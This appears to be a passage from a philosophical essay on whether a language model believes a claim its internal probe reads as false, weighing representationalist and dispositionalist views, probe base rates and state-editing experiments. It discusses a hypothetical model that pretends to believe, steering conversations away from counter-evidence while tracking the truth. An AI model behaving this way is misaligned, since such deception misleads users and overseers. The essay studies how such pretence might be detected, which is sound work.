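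| Schwitzgebel | It very probably believes* in the aether, but if it feels nothing it is at best an in-between believer |
| An interpretivist | It believes in the aether, unless supposing that it is pretending would predict its behaviour better |

Even a good probe can't settle by itself whether a model believes a claim. Suppose a model has passed every test on 1,000 claims but would drop 20 of them in some untested situation. A probe classifies 90 per cent of these 20 as false and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the other 980. It therefore flags 18 + 98 = 116 claims, of which the model would drop only 18, or about 16 per cent. This is still nearly eight times the original rate of 2 per cent, so further testing is most likely to be worthwhile on the flagged claims.

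Editing the state would help to decide between the verdicts. If researchers push the mark for the aether towards "true", then further towards "false", and nothing the model says or does changes, the state fails the standard of use. A representationalist would then have little reason to call it the model's belief and would need to look for another state. If the edit does change the model's behaviour, some changes would suggest pretence. Liars have to keep track of the truth, if only to avoid questions that would expose them. If the model had been steering conversations away from the experiments that count against the aether, and stopped when researchers changed the mark to "true", that would be good evidence of pretence. A dispositionalist could agree, because people who really believe something don't usually avoid the evidence so calculatedly.

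Researchers could also look for situations where the probe's reading starts to predict the model's answers. They might raise the stakes, offer new evidence or remove the signs of a test, as Friedman and Duede's approach would suggest. If the model stopped endorsing the aether in some of these situations, a representationalist would say that the probe had been right, and a dispositionalist would say that the model had been pretending or was in between believing and not believing. They would still disagree about what belief is but would expect the same behaviour from the model.

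If the model used the mark only to keep up its pretence, and would not drop the pretence in any circumstances, it would be like the actor who never leaves her part. A representationalist would say that it doesn't believe in the aether, and a dispositionalist who counts only outward behaviour would say that it does. No further experiment could settle their disagreement, because they would already agree about how the model works and about everything it would do.
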